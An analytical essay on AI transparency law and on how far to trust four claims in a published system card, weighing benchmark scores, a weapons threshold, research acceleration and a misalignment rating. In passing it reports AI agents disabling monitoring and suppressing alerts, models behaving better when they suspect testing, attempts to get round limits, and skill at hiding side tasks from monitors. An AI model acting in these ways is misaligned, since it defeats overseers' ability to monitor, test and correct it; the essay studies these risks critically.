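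Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to block a law requiring it to publish information about its datasets. The company argued that its choice of datasets is a trade secret, so forced disclosure would take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law violates its freedom of speech and is too vague. The property argument has some basis in a 1984 case about pesticide data, in which the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution can protect trade secrets from the government. But the court gave much weaker protection to data that a company had submitted knowing the government might disclose it.

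In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend AB 2013 while xAI's case continued, finding that the company hadn't shown it was likely to win. The ruling didn't settle whether the law is constitutional. The lawsuit shows that xAI values secrecy enough to pay for litigation, but it doesn't show whether the company worries more about competitors or copyright claims.

### How liability changes what companies write

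A company can reduce its legal risk by telling the truth, but also by saying less. An investigator can use company records to disprove a false claim that a filter blocked 97% of 2,000 dangerous requests, but can't easily disprove a claim that the company "takes safety seriously". American courts often dismiss investors' legal claims over such vague, optimistic statements because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on them.

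SB 53 also discourages specific disclosures, because a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. The attorney general can more easily enforce a promise to test every model for at least four weeks before release than a promise to test "as appropriate", which lets the company do almost anything. The law encourages disclosures that go beyond its requirements, but doesn't reward them. A short summary can satisfy the law, and each extra detail may give a future opponent something to challenge.

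A company's disclosures about failures can also be used as evidence against it in court. According to the Associated Press, Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own disclosure in October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. It also cites a research report, published a month later, in which OpenAI found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Both publications helped outsiders understand the risks, but OpenAI's lawyers may now think it should have published less. However, a company that hides a known failure may face a worse case if the failure comes out later.

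Readers can look for these effects by comparing how a company words the same claim in different places. If a launch post promises that people monitor every test and the registration statement mentions only "monitoring processes", the company may have been unwilling to defend the stronger claim in court. Its lawyers may also have shortened the sentence for a harmless reason, so the difference doesn't prove that the post was false. But until the company explains the difference, readers should rely on the weaker wording.

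## One system card assessed claim by claim

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and published its system card on 22 September 2026. Four of the card's claims are of very different kinds: a test score, a conclusion about weapons, a measurement of the company's own research and an overall risk rating.

A reader can ask the same six questions about each claim. Could an outsider check it? Does it serve the company's interest or go against it? Are the authors competent on this point? What did they leave out? Who else has seen the evidence, and on what terms? What would the consequences of a false statement be?

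### What Anthropic claimed

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of complex tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Mynavi News' *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」発表、Fable 5.1並みの性能 運用コストはOpus 5比40%減* (2026) gives Anthropic's published comparison scores as 57.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 52.3% for Claude Opus 5. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 mentions gains in this kind of work but doesn't give the score.

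The other three claims are in that summary. On weapons, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having "CB-1 capabilities" but not "CB-2 capabilities". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, defines the terms. (Mythos 5.1 is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards for vetted users.) A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons.

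On research, Anthropic says its own measurements show no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its speed of development. On alignment, it says "the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low" and refers readers to its August 2026 Risk Report for the argument.

### What METR tested

METR (2026) evaluated Opus 5.5 before the model's release, without payment. It had access for 10 business days through Anthropic's customer API, half the time an independent evaluation often needs according to the AEF-1 standard. METR gave the model five tasks, including a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and a test of conceptual reasoning.

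METR asked whether using Opus 5.5 would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR signed off on the final text in the system card. Anthropic says external testing was consistent with its own conclusion about research.

METR said it wasn't verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies or assessing whether the model had particular alignment properties. Its evaluation is therefore relevant to the research claim but does little to confirm or contradict the other three.

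| Question | 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Below CB-2 | No sustained doubling | Misalignment risk is low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could an outsider check it? | Mostly, by repeating the test | Only with specialists and Anthropic's cooperation | Not without internal records | Only parts of the argument |
| Which way does Anthropic's interest run? | Towards a high score | Towards staying below the threshold | Both ways | Towards a low rating |
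| Are the authors competent? | Yes | Yes, if biologists did the work | They know the data, but separating AI's effect is hard | They know the model, but nobody has a proven method |
| What does the card's summary leave out? | The score and how Anthropic obtained it | The results and the list of remaining weaknesses | The measured acceleration | The probability that "low" stands for |
| Who else has seen the evidence? | No outsider appears to have published a repeat of the test | SecureBio is reviewing the August report's chapter, but Anthropic must approve publication | METR tested the model, and Anthropic could edit the summary | METR did not assess alignment |
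| What would a false statement cost? | Embarrassment, and possibly a consumer protection case | Up to $1 million under SB 53, or more in the EU | Possibly the same, if it misstated compliance with Anthropic's framework | Up to $1 million under SB 53, unless made reasonably and in good faith |

### The Terminal-Bench score

A reader can be confident that Opus 5.5 scored about 66% in Anthropic's own test. Other organisations can use the model, so Anthropic would risk exposure if it invented the number. Epoch AI also compared GPQA Diamond scores and found little inflation by leading developers. Anthropic published two unfavourable results, in which Astra beat Opus 5.5 at automating business processes and at scientific research tasks.

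Independent evidence supports the general claim that the model is strong. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked the model first on its overall index. But Opus 5.5 could lead that index whether it scored 66% or 60% on Terminal-Bench, so the ranking doesn't confirm that score.

The lead of 8.5 points over Astra is less certain than the score itself. How much of it could be luck depends on the number of tasks, n. If each model attempted every task once, the standard error of the difference would be about

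√[(0.664 × 0.336 + 0.579 × 0.421) / n]

The error is 6.8 points with 100 tasks, so the lead could easily be due to chance. With 500 tasks it falls to 3.1 points, and chance would be an unlikely explanation. The actual error is probably smaller because both models faced the same tasks, and repeated runs would reduce it further.

The two models may also have been tested under different conditions. In its card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic wrote that it generally took rivals' figures from their developers' published results or public leaderboards, and ran only some of the tests itself. If Astra's score here came from one of those sources, OpenAI's model may have had different software or a different amount of time.

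Customers may get yet another result. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads at default settings, but Digital Matters found it costs more at maximum effort. If Anthropic obtained the 66.4% at a high setting, customers couldn't expect both that score and the saving. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic reroutes most cybersecurity tasks to an older model, Opus 4.8. If Terminal-Bench includes such tasks, the score depends on whether rerouting was on during the test.

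Anthropic cautioned that small differences between scores no longer reliably predict differences in real use, and said that Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are closer in practice than in their scores. This is good advice, but it was easy for Anthropic to give, because it sells both models and has no reason to make Fable 5.1 look obsolete.

The most useful extra disclosure would be the result of every task in every run, with the settings for each model. Readers could then calculate the uncertainty and see whether a few kinds of task produced the lead. A programmer choosing between Opus 5.5 and Opus 5 could reasonably do without this, because the gap between them is 14 points and the same company probably tested both.

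### The weapons threshold

Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2 is probably right, but readers should be little more confident in it than in the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reached it partly by comparing the two models, which differed "only modestly" across its tests. It also found that Opus 5.5 "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

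"Several" may not mean all, so Opus 5.5 may have overcome some of the weaknesses. If so, it is still below the threshold only if the remaining weaknesses are serious enough by themselves. The summary says they limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce experts, but doesn't say what they are.

Anthropic held its earlier judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", so a judgement based on comparison with that model is uncertain too. Anthropic had used a similar argument in July. According to Zvi's *Claude Opus 5*, it judged Opus 5 roughly as capable as a Mythos model that hadn't crossed certain thresholds, and concluded that Opus 5 hadn't crossed them either. Zvi thought this made sense, and it does for one comparison, but small improvements can add up over several. If four successive models are each 10% better than the one before, the fourth is 46% better than the original. Anthropic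 reduces this problem by testing each new model as well as comparing it with an old one.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates the threshold definition for novel chemical and biological weapons. An update can make a threshold clearer, stricter or looser, so anyone comparing a conclusion from before August with a later one has to compare the definitions too.

Anthropic benefits from staying below the CB-2 threshold, so weak elicitation is a concern. But Anthropic accepted the less serious CB-1 rating and gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5.1. It isn't using the CB-2 conclusion to argue that the model needs no protection, so it gains less from an error in its favour.

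Suppose a reader who knew only about Mythos 5.1 thought there was an 80% chance that Opus 5.5 was below CB-2. If Anthropic is 1.5 times as likely to publish this conclusion when it is true as when it is false, the odds rise from 4 to 1 to 6 to 1, or about 86%. Readers who accept this evidence could still disagree about the release. Someone who trusts the safeguards may tolerate the remaining 14% chance that the conclusion is false, while someone worried about criminals stealing the model may find it far too high, because a thief could remove the safeguards.

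Publishing the detailed results could help people who want to make weapons, so the most valuable disclosure would be a judgement from outside specialists who had seen all the results. They would need to say how many of the disqualifying weaknesses remain and whether those are enough, and be free to publish an unfavourable answer. SecureBio's review of the August report can't fully do this, because Anthropic has to approve its publication and the report predates Opus 5.5.

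### The pace of AI research

The research claim is narrower than it first appears. "Sustained" allows for a short burst of faster progress, and "2×" for any speedup below that. "AI-attributable" means that Anthropic has to separate the effect of its models from other changes, such as more staff and computing power.

Whether the threshold is crossed can depend on how analysts separate AI's contribution from that of staff and computing power. Suppose Anthropic is making progress 2.4 times as fast as before. If staff and computing power account for a factor of 1.3, AI accounts for 2.4/1.3, or about 1.8, which is below the threshold. If they account for a factor of 1.15, AI accounts for about 2.1, which is above it. Careful analysts with the same records could choose either factor.

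The evidence behind such conclusions used to be thin. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between its newer models, so its conclusion about Opus 4.6 in February rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff, according to METR. Zvi similarly complained that the company was "going on vibes" in the Opus 5 card. By September, Anthropic had more evidence. Its card for Mythos 5.1 has sections on an internal test called CoBench, several broader measures of acceleration, the trend in its models' overall capability, and how the model falls short of human researchers.

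Anthropic's index of research automation offers a rough check. It put the share of research work that Claude led in August at 26%. If that is a share of working time, and Claude did its part instantly while everything else took as long as before, research would be faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

To double the overall pace, people would also have to do the other 74% about 1.5 times as fast. They may well be faster with Claude's help, but the index alone doesn't suggest a doubling. The index comes from the same company, though, so the agreement between the two claims isn't independent confirmation.

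METR's evaluation gives Anthropic's claim some support. Its tasks could reveal an ability to do AI research that Anthropic had underestimated, and Anthropic says external testing was consistent with its own. But a model's performance on five tasks can't show how fast Anthropic's research had been moving over the previous few months. To judge that, METR depended on what Anthropic told or showed it. METR also called the evaluation preliminary, and Anthropic had the right to edit the text.

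Anthropic's interests partly cancel out here. A doubling would impress investors, but it would also alarm regulators and raise the question of whether the company's safety work was keeping up. Its denial is therefore less suspect than an ordinary reassurance.

It is therefore more likely than not that Anthropic hadn't measured a sustained doubling by September. AI may still have been speeding up its work more than slightly, and the claim may not have stayed true for long. In its warning to investors, before its share offering in November, the company allowed for much faster progress soon. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update on public models, that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

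The best single addition would be Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration, with a margin of error. Estimates of 1.2 and 1.9 both fit the published sentence but have very different implications for the following year. If the margin ran from 1.4 to 2.6, readers would see that the measurements hadn't ruled out a doubling. A figure for each month would be better still, and would reveal little about how Anthropic trains its models.

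Some readers will trust the claim more than this because METR approved the summary of its own work. Others will trust it less because the company defined the measure, collected the data and decided how much of the change to attribute to AI.

### The misalignment rating

"Low" is the hardest of the four claims to assess because Anthropic's summary gives no number. One reader might take it to mean a probability of 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000. That difference matters a great deal when the risk is a catastrophe, but neither reader could show that Anthropic's statement was false.

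The rating had recently worsened. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 cited an assessment that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk. On 1 September, Anthropic changed the rating to "low" for Mythos 5.1, because disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The unfavourable change makes the rating more credible, but it is weaker evidence of candour than a voluntary admission, because "very low" would have been hard to defend after those disclosures.

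Most of the argument is in the August Risk Report, which Anthropic published in redacted form a month before it released Opus 5.5. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that any misalignment it knows about would probably do little harm, and that its safeguards would limit many of the remaining dangers. One step in this argument is the claim that unknown, severe misalignment across a model's whole behaviour is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with its experience of earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, an examination of how it trained the current models, and its alignment tests. It considers such misalignment "unlikely" based on two of these and only "somewhat unlikely" based on the other two.

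Four moderate pieces of evidence can add up to a strong conclusion, but only if they don't share a flaw. Suppose a reader starts with a 20% probability of severe misalignment, and each piece of evidence on its own would divide the odds by three. If each provides new information, the odds fall from 1 to 4 to 1 to 324, a probability of about 0.3%. If the last three repeat the first, the odds fall only to 1 to 12, or about 8%.

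A tendency to recognise tests and behave better in them could be such a flaw, because it would make both the alignment tests and the experience with earlier models look reassuring. Anthropic lists this as a limitation of its argument. Exame's *Anthropic lança Claude Opus 5.5, com desempenho do Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the company then found signs that Opus 5.5 often suspects it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real situations harder to predict, and that nobody yet knows how to design tests that catch every failure before release.

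The new evidence for Opus 5.5 comes mainly from an automated audit of nearly 2,000 simulated scenarios. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says the model got the best scores of any it has tested. Anthropic had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents. Opus 5.5 tried to get round its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1.

Suppose a model would do something seriously harmful in one of every 1,000 situations that it believes are real. If it treated all 2,000 scenarios as real, the audit would miss the problem about 14% of the time, since 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.14. If it recognised 70% of the scenarios as tests and behaved perfectly in those, only the other 600 could reveal the problem, and the audit would miss it about 55% of the time. Good audit results are therefore much weaker evidence when the model often suspects it is being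 tested.

The 85% reduction also has no stated baseline. If Opus 5 tried to get round its limits in 4% of tasks, the new rate would be 0.6%, or 6,000 attempts per million tasks, but if it did so in 0.1%, there would be 150. Help Net Security reports that all the attempts Anthropic found were low-severity and that the model had reported each one itself. The self-reporting could mean that Opus 5.5 is honest about its misbehaviour, or that the tests mostly find the misbehaviour it admits.

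Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 gives another reason for caution. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic took this as weak evidence that the model might be harder to monitor. If Opus 5.5 has the same skills, the step about covert abilities in the August argument is weaker.

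Outsiders had seen more of the evidence for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. METR (2026) read an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on that model's sabotage risk. METR explicitly excluded alignment from its assessment of Opus 5.5. Anthropic also named Frontier Design as an outside evaluator, but readers can't tell from the name alone what Frontier Design tested or whether it could publish criticism.

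The evidence supports only the conclusion that Opus 5.5 behaved better than its predecessors in Anthropic's tests. The "low" rating is best read as the informed opinion of people who know the model well and benefit from releasing it. A reader who thinks today's models couldn't carry out a catastrophic plan even if they tried may reasonably accept the rating, but one who doubts that may just as reasonably consider the question open, because the tests can't settle how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking.

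Another audit by Anthropic would do little to resolve that disagreement. METR has proposed examining whether a developer's internal AI agents could cause serious harm without being caught. Publishing the result of such a test at Anthropic would change confidence in the rating more than anything else. If outsiders found that the company's monitoring reliably caught agents trying to evade it, the risk could be low even if the model's good behaviour in tests was misleading. If the agents often escaped notice, the rating would depend almost entirely on the model not attempting serious harm.
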